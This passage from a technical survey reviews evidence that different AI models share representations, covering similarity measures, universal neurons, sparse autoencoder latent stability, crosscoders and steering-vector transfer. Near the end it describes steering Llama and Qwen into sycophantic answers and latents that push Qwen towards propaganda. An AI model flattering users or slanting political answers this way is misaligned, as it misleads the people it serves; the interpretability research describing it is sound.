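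Some loss is inevitable, since the weights can only lower a score. But scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees, and the same happened with videos and text. This suggests that better models agree more on which items are related, but not on the exact distances between them.

However, it is doubtful whether the tree measures global structure, as the six words from the earlier worked example show. In one model the words lay in the order cat, dog, rose, tulip, car, van, and in the other in the order cat, dog, car, van, rose, tulip. When words lie on a line, the tree links each word to the next. The two trees therefore share three of their five links (cat–dog, rose–tulip and car–van), which gives a tree score of 0.6, although the models' overall arrangements are almost unrelated by RSA. The shared links all join nearest neighbours, while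 the links between the animals, flowers and vehicles are all different.

Shi and colleagues proved that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. On the vision and language models, such links made up about 88% of those that the trees shared. This figure alone proves little, because they also make up about 85% of each tree, but it does mean that the tree score mostly repeats a neighbour score with *k* = 1. Evidence of global agreement has to come from the remaining links, which bridge separate groups of items. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these bridges than chance would predict, so there is some agreement on how groups connect. Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that the number of shared bridges rises with model size.

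Shi and colleagues also tested whether the distances in two models might follow the same order but be stretched differently, which would lower CKA even though the same pairs were more alike in both. If so, a curve that converts one model's distances into the other's should fit much better than a straight line. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the typical difference, so the models differ in which pairs are more alike, and not only in the scale of the distances.

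### Stronger language models

If the original trend holds, newer and better language models should agree with vision models even more. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models in the original set-up. They fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had used, then tested it on newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original models, on at least one benchmark.

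The line failed to predict the newer models' scores on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, with *R*² ranging from −1.75 to −0.58. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and any value below 0 is worse than assigning every model the average score. The newer models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off while their test scores kept improving. Leaving out models with additional training for instructions or reasoning made no difference, and neither did using larger versions of DINOv2.

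The prediction did somewhat better on benchmarks closer to the original measure of ability, with an *R*² of 0.30 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text. These are arguably fairer tests, because the hypothesis links similarity to how well a model captures the statistics of its data, and a model can improve at arithmetic without learning anything about what things look like. But the newest models already score near the top of such benchmarks, so it is hard to see whether a trend continues. The partial success also disappeared with calibrated CKA or RSA as the similarity measure.

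Agreement could also have levelled off because the tests held the vision side fixed. A vision model can limit agreement if it doesn't represent what a better language model has learned. Nobody has yet repeated the test with vision and language models that improve together. The results count against the idea that more capable language models are always more like vision models, but they don't show that agreement has reached its limit.

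### How much of the possible agreement models reach

A neighbour score of 0.135 or an RSA of 0.5 is hard to judge without knowing what two good models of the same kind would get. Koepke and colleagues therefore divided the agreement between vision and language models by the agreement between vision models. They used class-labelled ImageNet photographs and had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA.

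The difference comes from what each measure emphasises. Koepke and colleagues rebuilt the representations using only the few directions in which the items vary most. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, and with these three alone the RSA between vision and language models was 0.75. As they added more directions, it fell to 0.55. The added directions were similar across vision models and also across language models, so they weren't noise. Each kind of model has finer structure that the other doesn't match.

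Missing information in the captions explains only part of this gap. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, and language models given the same captions ordered images within a class very similarly, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. But no caption describes everything in a photograph, and words beyond the first 250 may add little of the information a vision model uses. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary detailed descriptions don't close the gap, but not that the two kinds of model would still differ if they had exactly the same information.

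The figures also support the *Umwelten* interpretation less clearly than its summary suggests. If models shared broad categories but differed in the details, agreement should be close to the ceiling between classes and much lower within them. For the centres of the classes, RSA was 0.79 between vision and language models and 0.94 between the least similar vision models, a ratio of about 84%. Within classes, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the ceiling. Agreement relative to vision models is therefore about the same at both levels, and is much lower only for the ordering of all pairs taken together. The larger collections are better evidence than this breakdown that models share categories but differ in detail.

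The remaining similarity between image and text representations is real but coarse. It is well above chance in all 204 pairs of models, and it increased with language ability among the models that Huh and colleagues studied. It isn't specific to photographs, since Gröger and colleagues found the same calibrated trend between language models and the larger video models. For sound, Koepke and colleagues found no increase with language ability, perhaps because the captions of their recordings were so short. These measurements provide little support for the stronger claim that vision and language models are approaching one representation with the same distances between things.

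A different kind of experiment uses a weaker test of similarity, which models pass more easily. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Huh and colleagues cite, trained a single linear map from a vision model's activations into a language model, and the combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. The two models don't need to agree on neighbours or distances for this to work, since a linear map can change both. The vision model only needs to represent useful properties along directions, and the language model needs to be able to use them after the mapping. A vision model and a language model may therefore share many features even though they disagree about which two photographs are most alike.

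## Whether the same features recur in different language models

Researchers can compare two language models by running both on the same text and looking for features that are active in the same places, with no need to match images to captions. Early comparisons used single neurons. Later ones use the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and their results depend heavily on how consistently SAEs find the same latents.

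### Neurons in five versions of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They regarded a change of seed as the smallest difference two models can have, so the result should indicate the most similarity to expect between models. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens, then found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models for each neuron in one model, much as Li and colleagues had done for image networks.

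With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation will be fairly high even if the match means nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also replaced the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons, which roughly amounts to rotating the activation space, and found the best correlation with a mixture. They scored each neuron by

excess = average over the other models of (ρ_neuron − ρ_mixture)

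where ρ_neuron is the best correlation with a single neuron and ρ_mixture is the best correlation with a random mixture. A neuron that correlates just as well with random mixtures has an excess of zero.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that they had no principled reason for choosing this threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met it (about 1.3%). The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which belongs to another family of open models. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M has the same width and depth as GPT-2 small, so size alone can't explain why its share is lower.

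A neuron's best correlation with a neuron in another model was similar across the four other models, with the highest and lowest differing by only 0.049 on average. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

Most of the universal neurons that the team examined had a clear interpretation. The largest family responds to one particular word or part of a word and sits mainly in the first two layers. Some of these neurons respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The team found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other families respond to the previous token (for example, if it contains a comma), to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Others respond to topics and contexts, such as medical writing or places in Japan. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of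 a group of next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.

Apart from the topic neurons, these families respond to features about as close to the raw text as edges and curves are to a photograph. They therefore extend the evidence for universality to a new kind of data, but hardly to a higher level of abstraction. The classification method may be part of the reason, since the team's automated tests relied largely on properties of words and grammar, and topics are harder to test for.

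Superposition could also cause a count of matching neurons to miss many shared features. Suppose two models both represent commas, Canada and plural nouns. A neuron in the first model responds to commas and Canada, and the closest neuron in the second responds to commas and plural nouns. If the three properties are unrelated and affect the neurons equally, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.5. If each neuron instead responds to five such properties, and the two neurons share only one, the correlation is 0.2. Neither pair would pass the threshold, even though both models represent all of these properties.

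The activations fit this explanation. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected if each represents one thing. Other neurons' activations mostly follow a bell curve, as expected if each neuron adds up many unrelated signals. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does, and proposed repeating the comparison with dictionaries of features.

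### Pairing latents after training

To compare two models through SAEs, researchers can train a separate SAE on each and then look for latents that correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in five steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and their SAEs, and record how active each latent is at every token. The models have to split text into tokens in the same way, or the records won't line up.
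2. For each latent in one SAE, find the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Discard pairs that respond strongly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, and pairs whose five strongest examples have no word in common. Where several latents have the same partner, discard those pairs too.
4. List the directions of the remaining latents in each model's activation space, with partners in the same order, and measure how similar the two lists are.
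5. Repeat the measurement with random partners to see what chance would give.

Lan and colleagues used two measures in the fourth step, RSA and SVCCA. They applied RSA to the distances between latents instead of between inputs. SVCCA keeps the directions along which each list varies most and averages the canonical correlations between the two sets of directions.

These measures test a hypothesis that Lan and colleagues call analogous feature universality and regard as a form of weak universality. Under this hypothesis, two SAEs may have different latents, but the spaces those latents span are alike up to a transformation such as a rotation. Lan and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that latents for the months lie in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The circles could be tilted differently in each model, but January would still be next to February.

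Their clearest result came from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models. SVCCA between layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. RSA was much lower, at 0.195, but still far above its chance level of 0.0004. Middle layers were generally the most similar, while similarity at the first layer was no better than chance. SVCCA was only 0.3 for a late layer of Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B.

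Lan and colleagues also tested groups of latents that respond to related words. Between middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for 24 latents about emotions and 0.65 for 126 about the calendar. Random pairing within the same groups gave 0.15 and 0.07. Between two Gemma models, the score for 21 latents about countries was 0.39, against 0.17 for random pairing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chance scores were higher for smaller groups, so scores for groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

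The third step, which matters most for interpreting these results, typically left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% in the Llama comparison. A score of 0.70 therefore means that the latents that respond to similar words in both models also have similar arrangements, not that 70% of the features are shared. The scores can depend strongly on which pairs remain. For one pair of layers in the Pythia models, SVCCA rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when the team removed latents that shared a partner.

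Only SVCCA ignores stretching, so the gap between the two measures shows that the matched latents are much more similar in the information a linear map can carry over than in the distances between features.

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used the same method to study the effect of model size. They compared more layers of the two Gemma-2 models and found a maximum SVCCA of 0.73 and a maximum RSA of 0.22, again between middle layers. Random pairing gave an SVCCA of at most 0.034. The models evidently have similar features even though the larger one has about four times as many parameters. But both come from the same developer and family, so this result provides little evidence about models whose training had less in common.

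Son and colleagues also combined groups of related words. Nature and people together scored 0.63, while countries and people scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for random pairing. They attribute the low score to models seldom grouping countries with people during training. That is doubtful, since texts often mention people and countries together. The low score also came from a different pair of layers, so the two scores can't be compared fairly.

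### A Transformer and a Mamba model

A harder test is to compare models with different architectures. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token, while a Mamba model keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token. Both models were trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, and use the same tokens.

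Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both models. For every Pythia latent, they took the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba, then averaged these maxima. They did this without filtering the latents first, so the average covers the whole dictionary.

They also applied the method to two comparisons with fewer differences. One compared Pythia with another Pythia model that had a different seed. The other compared two separately trained SAEs from the same Pythia model. For a lower limit, they used random artificial latents as sparse as Mamba's.

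| What the Pythia latents are compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random latents | Less than 1% chance of exceeding 0.196 |
| Latents from Mamba | 0.681 |
| Latents from a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| Latents from another SAE on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

Pythia's latents matched Mamba's almost as well as they matched those of a second Pythia trained from a different seed. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the best correlation with a Mamba latent was within 0.05 of the best correlation with a latent in the second Pythia. Neurons matched far less well, with an average best correlation of 0.291.

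The most useful comparison is between two SAEs trained on the same model, which should find the same features if SAEs are reliable. Their average was 0.806 rather than a perfect 1. Using a different Pythia model lowered the average by a further 0.081, and using Mamba lowered it by another 0.044. About three-fifths of the total shortfall, 0.194 out of 0.319, was therefore present even when both SAEs were trained on the same model. The search through Mamba's layers had twice as many candidates as the search through Pythia's, which may have slightly raised Mamba's average, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

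Matching latents also had similar relative depths. A latent in layer 4 of Pythia, for example, was most likely to have its match near layer 8 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions held for versions of both models with 2.8 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand and found that complex latents could have lower correlations than simple ones without being less similar in meaning. A latent for the phrase "more or less" is active in only one kind of context, so two good versions of it will agree closely. Two versions of a latent for titles of books and hymns may disagree on many borderline cases. Because complexity lowers a latent's correlation in any model, Wang and colleagues recommend subtracting its best correlation in a second Pythia model from the correlation being measured.

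It is hard to tell from correlations alone whether abstract features are less universal. If a latent for honesty correlated less across two models than a latent for the letter *q*, the models might represent honesty differently, or the honesty latent might be harder for any SAE to reproduce.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

The largest objection to matching latents comes from experiments on a single language model. Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed may share as few as 30% of their latents. That figure, which Lim, Dasari and colleagues cite in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), comes from SAEs trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations, so none of the difference can come from the language model.

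For each latent, the SAE uses one direction to detect the feature in the activations and another to add it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched latents one to one by each kind of direction and checked whether the two matchings agreed. This test is stricter than looking for the best correlation in any layer, which helps explain why the 30% looks so much worse than Wang and colleagues' 0.806.

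A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input instead of using the standard penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than standard ones, even when both had the same number of latents active at a time. Overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds fell as *k* increased and rose with longer training.

Lim and colleagues measured how *k* affects the stability of SAE latents in Pythia-70M. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents for each value of *k* and counted a latent as stable if both of the other SAEs contained a latent with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). After a billion tokens of training, 64% of latents were stable with *k* = 64 and 56% with *k* = 128, but only 3% with *k* = 256. Most latents in the *k* = 256 SAEs had stopped activating, and only about 16% of the rest were stable.

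A likely reason is that the activations have only 512 dimensions. An SAE that can use 256 latents at a time can reconstruct them in many ways, so it is less likely to settle on a particular set of latents. Lim and colleagues also trained all three SAEs on the same data in the same order, which probably made them easier to match. SAEs trained on the data in different orders might agree less.

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents on Pythia-70M and found no consistent trend in similarity. However, they trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, and fewer than 4% of the pairs passed their filters.

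### Unstable latents in a stable space

Some of the missing latents may be different descriptions of the same thing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues trained many SAEs and estimated how often each latent reappeared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that recurred from seed to seed. Each SAE seemed to learn a different set of directions within the same subspaces.

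Three dimensions are enough to show how this defeats a matching test. Suppose one SAE uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

(⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔).

The directions within each set are mutually perpendicular and span the whole space. But the highest cosine between directions from the two sets is ⅔, just below the usual threshold of 0.7. The test would therefore find no features shared by the SAEs, even though either set can reproduce every point in the space. Li and colleagues had found the same thing among the neurons of image networks.

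This is also how Lan and colleagues could find similar spaces despite the low overlap between individual latents. The subspace can be used to test whether two models store information about, say, verb tense. A claim that both models have one particular feature, such as a latent for the past tense of irregular verbs, also depends on the choice of directions within the subspace.

Lim and colleagues looked for ways to identify stable latents from a single SAE. The best indicator was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to arrange the directions. When one stable and one unstable latent are picked at random, the stable one is more crowded in 82% of cases. How often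 the latents are active can be used to identify the stable one in only 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

Latents in crowded regions might match only because another SAE is likely to have some direction nearby, which could pass the threshold without representing the same feature. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing activations. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was even higher in the most crowded regions. The matches therefore appear to be real, at least in what the latents respond to. This result is consistent with the account of reproducible subspaces, which concerns the latents that fail to match.

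### How much more data helps

SAEs might agree if they had enough training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with an SAE of the same type trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They tested standard SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

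| SAE type | Shared after 5 million tokens | After 25 million | After 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

SAEs trained on 25 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. An SAE can therefore pass the usual test of quality while most of its latents would still change with more training. A looser test, which didn't require high cosines, gave a better result. With 50 million tokens, 83% of BatchTopK latents had the same partner by both directions. But latents matched this way can have little in common. In a standard SAE trained on 5 million tokens, for example, a latent for words about cancer and medical research matched one for mathematical expressions and code.

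These percentages measure agreement across different amounts of data, not different seeds. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the matched features had the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights, so SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

Lim and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different seeds and found that more data helped a lot when *k* = 64. Among latents that matched in either both other SAEs or neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. With *k* = 256, stability stayed near zero throughout. Ghosh and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests why more data doesn't always help. They proved that SAEs trained on more and more data will converge on the same latents if there is only one best dictionary and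 training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data can't determine which one an SAE learns.

### The case for stable atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is one best dictionary after all. They assume that a model builds its representation of a text *x* as

*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*x*)*a*₂ + … + *z*_M(*x*)*a*_M

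where each *a* is a fixed direction, each *z*(*x*) is the strength of one feature in the text, and only a few features are present at a time. If the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, Peng and colleagues prove that this set of features has a special status. Any smaller dictionary that describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts.

Intuitively, a word like "sidewalktree" saves space only for someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks. To describe a tree in a field, that person would have to say "sidewalktree without the sidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks also appear alone, separate words for them allow shorter descriptions.

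On this theory, a small SAE recovers the most common atomic features, and a larger one recovers the same features plus some rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, compared with 0% in most cases for principal components, an older way of finding the main directions in data.

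These figures make it hard to dismiss latents as accidents of training. But 70% is the share of a small dictionary's latents that persist in larger ones, so it doesn't cover the many latents that only the larger ones contain. The theory also implies that common features are the easiest to reproduce, but Lim and colleagues found that frequency was a poor predictor of stability. Even if every model is built from atoms, the theory allows two models to have different ones.

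### Comparing a match rate with its ceiling

Because SAEs are unstable, a failed match between latents from two models is ambiguous. The second model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed it. The match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model gives an estimate of how often SAEs miss features, so it is the ceiling for the match rate between different models.

Suppose the features of model A also exist in model B in a proportion *s*, and an SAE recovers any existing feature in recognisable form with probability *r*. Two SAEs on model A will then match at a rate of *r*, and SAEs on the two models at a rate of *s* × *r*. Dividing the second rate by the first gives *s*. The same rate between models can mean very different things:

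| Match rate between models | Match rate on the same model | Estimated share of features in common |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 30% | 90% |
| 27% | 64% | 42% |
| 48% | 64% | 75% |
| 3% | 3% | 100%, but with almost no evidence |

The same-model rates here come from measurements by Paulo and Belrose and by Lim and colleagues, but the rates between models are invented. A researcher who saw only the 27% could not tell whether the models were almost identical or mostly different. The SAEs in the last row are too unreliable to make the comparison worthwhile.

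Dividing the between-model rate by the same-model rate overestimates how many features two models share if shared features are easier to recover than the rest. For example, suppose half of model A's features exist in model B, and SAEs recover those 90% of the time and the others only 40% of the time. The same-model rate is then 65% and the between-model rate 45%, so the estimate is 69% when the models really share half. One remedy is to compare latents individually, as Wang and colleagues did when they subtracted each latent's correlation in another Pythia model. Another would be to identify latents that recur across seeds first and look only for their partners. Crowding could help identify those latents with less compute, since Lim and colleagues' predictor worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as on the small one for which they built it.

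The ceiling has to be measured with SAEs trained in the same way as the ones in the comparison. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70M and found an average SVCCA of only 0.376 between matching layers, well below the 0.70 they had measured between two different Gemma models. Two copies of one model can't really be less alike than two different models. These SAEs had seen only 100 million tokens, and Lan and colleagues thought the SAEs had captured the features poorly. On a tiny model trained on simple children's stories, two SAEs with different seeds scored 0.94.

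Comparisons between models also need a baseline, because latents can match for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. An SAE trained on a network with random weights still has latents that respond to single words, because the network's input contains those words. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and randomised versions of Pythia-70M and found little similarity, with about 1% of the pairs passing their filters. This is only somewhat reassuring, because just 2–4% passed when they used similar SAEs on trained models.

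Once the ceiling is taken into account, the comparison of Pythia and Mamba is the best evidence so far that language models share individual features. The correlation between the two models was 0.681, about 84% of the same-model ceiling of 0.806, without any selection of latents. The evidence is strongest for small models trained on the same text, the case that strong universality describes. It doesn't yet establish strong universality, because even a correlation close to the ceiling wouldn't settle the question for latents that SAEs can't reproduce. Models with different training data and different tokens are harder to compare, and the usual method of pairing latents doesn't work for them at all.

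Researchers can avoid the pairing problem by training one dictionary on both models at once. But a good match in activations, however they obtain it, shows only that two latents respond to the same text. Lim and colleagues point out that researchers need an intervention to test whether the latents have the same effect on what their models do next.

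## Whether features and directions can be carried from one language model to another

If two models share a feature, a direction that represents it in one model should have the same effect when translated into the other. Testing this requires a map between the two activation spaces, and the strength of the evidence depends on how flexible that map is.

### How much a working map proves

If the map could be any function, transfer could work perfectly even between models with no features in common. As long as model A's activations preserve its input text, the map could recover that text, run a copy of model B's early layers on it, and output exactly what B would have computed.

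Suppose language model A has one direction for whether a text is in French and another for whether it is a question, while model B has a direction for texts with exactly one of these properties. A linear map can't produce B's feature from A's two directions, because no weighted sum of them gives it, but a small nonlinear network could compute it. So if a linear map does carry one of B's features over, A must already represent that feature as a direction.

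A rotation is even more rigid because it must also preserve distances. Success with a rigid map is better evidence of shared features than success with a flexible one. Both kinds of map need testing on new texts, however, since even a rotation between two 4,096-dimensional spaces has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers.

### Training one dictionary on several models

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a kind of SAE that learns one dictionary for the activations of two or more models, so latent 4,000 is the same entry for all of them. For models that split text into different tokens, it works as follows:

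1. Align the text. One model may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". An algorithm compares the next piece of text in each model and extends the shorter piece until they match. It then takes each model's activation at the last token of its piece.
2. Encode the activations. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations *x* into one score per latent. The lists of scores have the same length even if the models have different widths.
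3. Select latents. The crosscoder combines the models' scores and keeps the highest *k*, like a TopK SAE.
4. Decode the result. Each model's own decoder, which has one direction per latent, produces a reconstruction *x̂* of that model's activations.

Each latent therefore has a direction in every model, and researchers can carry a feature from model A to model B by looking up its direction in B's decoder. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) aligned more than 99% of their sample texts for both pairs of models.

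*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a dictionary of this kind on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, four models from different developers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time. When the team simply added the four models' scores, Gemma's made up 93% of the total because its activations are much larger than the others'. The team corrected for this by dividing each model's vector of scores by its norm before adding them. In half of the training steps, the team selected the latents using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the dictionary would also work with each model on its own.

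The training loss has two main parts:

loss = average error in rebuilding *x*_A from A's own latents + average error in rebuilding *x*_B from A's latents

The averages cover all models and all ordered pairs of models. The method adjusts one model's latents for the difference in scale before using them to reconstruct another model's activations.

When each model selected its own latents, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The median correlation between a latent's activations in different models was 0.785, compared with the 0.428 that Ognev and colleagues got by training separate SAEs and matching their latents afterwards.

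The second comparison makes the models look more alike than it should. Matching two separate SAEs trained on the same Qwen model gave a median of only 0.770, slightly below the score for four different models with a shared dictionary. Much of the improvement must therefore come from removing the variation between SAEs trained with different seeds. Some may come from the loss, which favors using the same latents in the same way across models.

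### Which results don't come from the training loss

In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the part of the loss that trains one model's latents to reconstruct another's activations. Each model's reconstruction of its own activations barely changed, but the correlation between models fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the variance that one model's latents explained in another fell from 60% to 4%. One model's latents can therefore be decoded into another largely because of that part of the loss. The remaining correlation also depends on training, because the models still had to share a selection of latents.

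Better evidence comes from properties that the loss doesn't reward directly:

| Measurement | Shared latents | Control | Does the loss reward it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that all four models select for the same token | 59 of 128 | about 3 | Yes |
| Correlation of activations | 0.785 | about 0 | Yes |
| Arrangement of the latents' directions (RSA) | 0.31 | 0.00 | No |
| Arrangement of the latents' directions (SVCCA) | 0.34 | 0.17 | No |
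| Overlap in the next tokens that a latent promotes | 0.19 | 0.00 | No |

The loss gives each latent a useful direction in every model, but it doesn't require two related latents to have similar directions in every model, or a latent to make the same words more likely in each model. Both kinds of agreement are above chance, but much weaker than the agreement that training rewards. The measured overlap in promoted tokens is probably lower than the true overlap, because the team compared exact strings. For example, one latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

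Steering gave similar results. The team added the directions for 12 latents to each of the four models and had language models judge whether each latent's concept appeared in the text. At twice a latent's usual strong activation, its concept appeared 30 to 42 percentage points more often, though the text became less coherent. Random latents at the same strength changed the rate by at most 4 points. Latents for topics such as geology steered most models, but latents for particular words, such as the names of months, steered none of them, even though they detected those words in all four.

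Another check is to freeze the dictionary and attach a new model by training only that model's encoder and decoder, so the old models' latents can't change to suit the new one. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn and then attached it. On average, the attached model's encoder and decoder explained 97.9% as much variance as its own SAE, and its latents correlated with the other models' as strongly as if all four had been trained together. The share of variance was about 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different type of attention in three of every four blocks.

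However, for a model with 2,048-dimensional activations, the new encoder and decoder have about 134 million weights, and they are trained partly to work with the latents that the old models select. The team also tried a more rigid method, fitting a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen's and then using Qwen's existing encoder. This explained only 69% as much variance as Gemma's own SAE, but the correlation with the other models' latents was still 0.722, compared with 0.785 for the flexible method. This is some of the best evidence in the study. A linear map carries over most of the information about when a latent is active, though much less of the full activation.

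### Moving a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested a joint dictionary on directions it hadn't learned. They trained the dictionary, a crosscoder, on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. They then used a separate method to find a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic, so that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. No latent's direction in Llama had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with this vector, so the dictionary didn't contain a copy of it.

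To translate the vector, they found the ten shared latents whose directions in Llama were closest to it. They then took a weighted average of the same latents' directions in Qwen:

*v*_Qwen = Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ,Qwen / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ,Qwen is the direction of latent *i* in Qwen, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the cosine between the same latent's direction in Llama and the original vector. For example, a latent with a cosine of 0.38 gets twice the weight of one with a cosine of 0.19. They then scaled the result to the length of the original vector.

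Adding this vector to Qwen produced sycophantic answers much like those the original vector produced in Llama. Nobody adjusted the translation to make Qwen sycophantic, and it uses only ten latents, so the result supports the claim that the two models store related behaviour along corresponding directions. But Jiralerspong and Bricken present the result mainly through examples of the models' answers. A comparison with a sycophancy vector found in Qwen itself would show how much of the effect the translation preserves.

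### Features that appear in only one model

The main purpose of their study was to find differences. Ordinary crosscoders are poorly suited to this, because a latent that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model. Researchers usually look for exclusive latents after training by comparing the lengths of each latent's directions in the two models:

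*R* = ‖*d*_A‖ / (‖*d*_A‖ + ‖*d*_B‖)

A value near 1 means that the latent belongs almost entirely to A, and a value near 0 means that it belongs to B. But even among the 500 latents most biased towards Llama, their average value was only 0.89.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary of 131,072 latents before training. Llama and Qwen each get 5% of the latents, which can rebuild only that model's activations, and the other 90% can rebuild both models' activations. In tests on artificial data with known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive.

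To check whether a latent is really exclusive, they calculated an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder:

1. Train a linear map, plus a constant shift, between the two models' activations.
2. Use it to translate the latent's direction from its own model into the other.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction at several strengths, using open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something".
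4. Have an AI model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 (different) to 5 (identical), and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the translated direction had an entirely different effect. Only latents with a clear effect in their own model were scored, because a latent without one would otherwise look exclusive to that model. A poor map can still make the score too high, because the score measures failure to transfer.

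Several political latents scored 5. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening one of its latents produced an answer resembling Chinese Communist Party propaganda, while weakening it produced a more truthful one. A latent in Llama had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. Both latents had almost no effect when the researchers transferred them to the other model.

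These results concern how the models represent a view, so Llama may know the Chinese government's position well without having a single direction that makes it argue for that position. The latents also aren't evidence against strong universality, because Meta and Alibaba probably trained their models quite differently on political questions.

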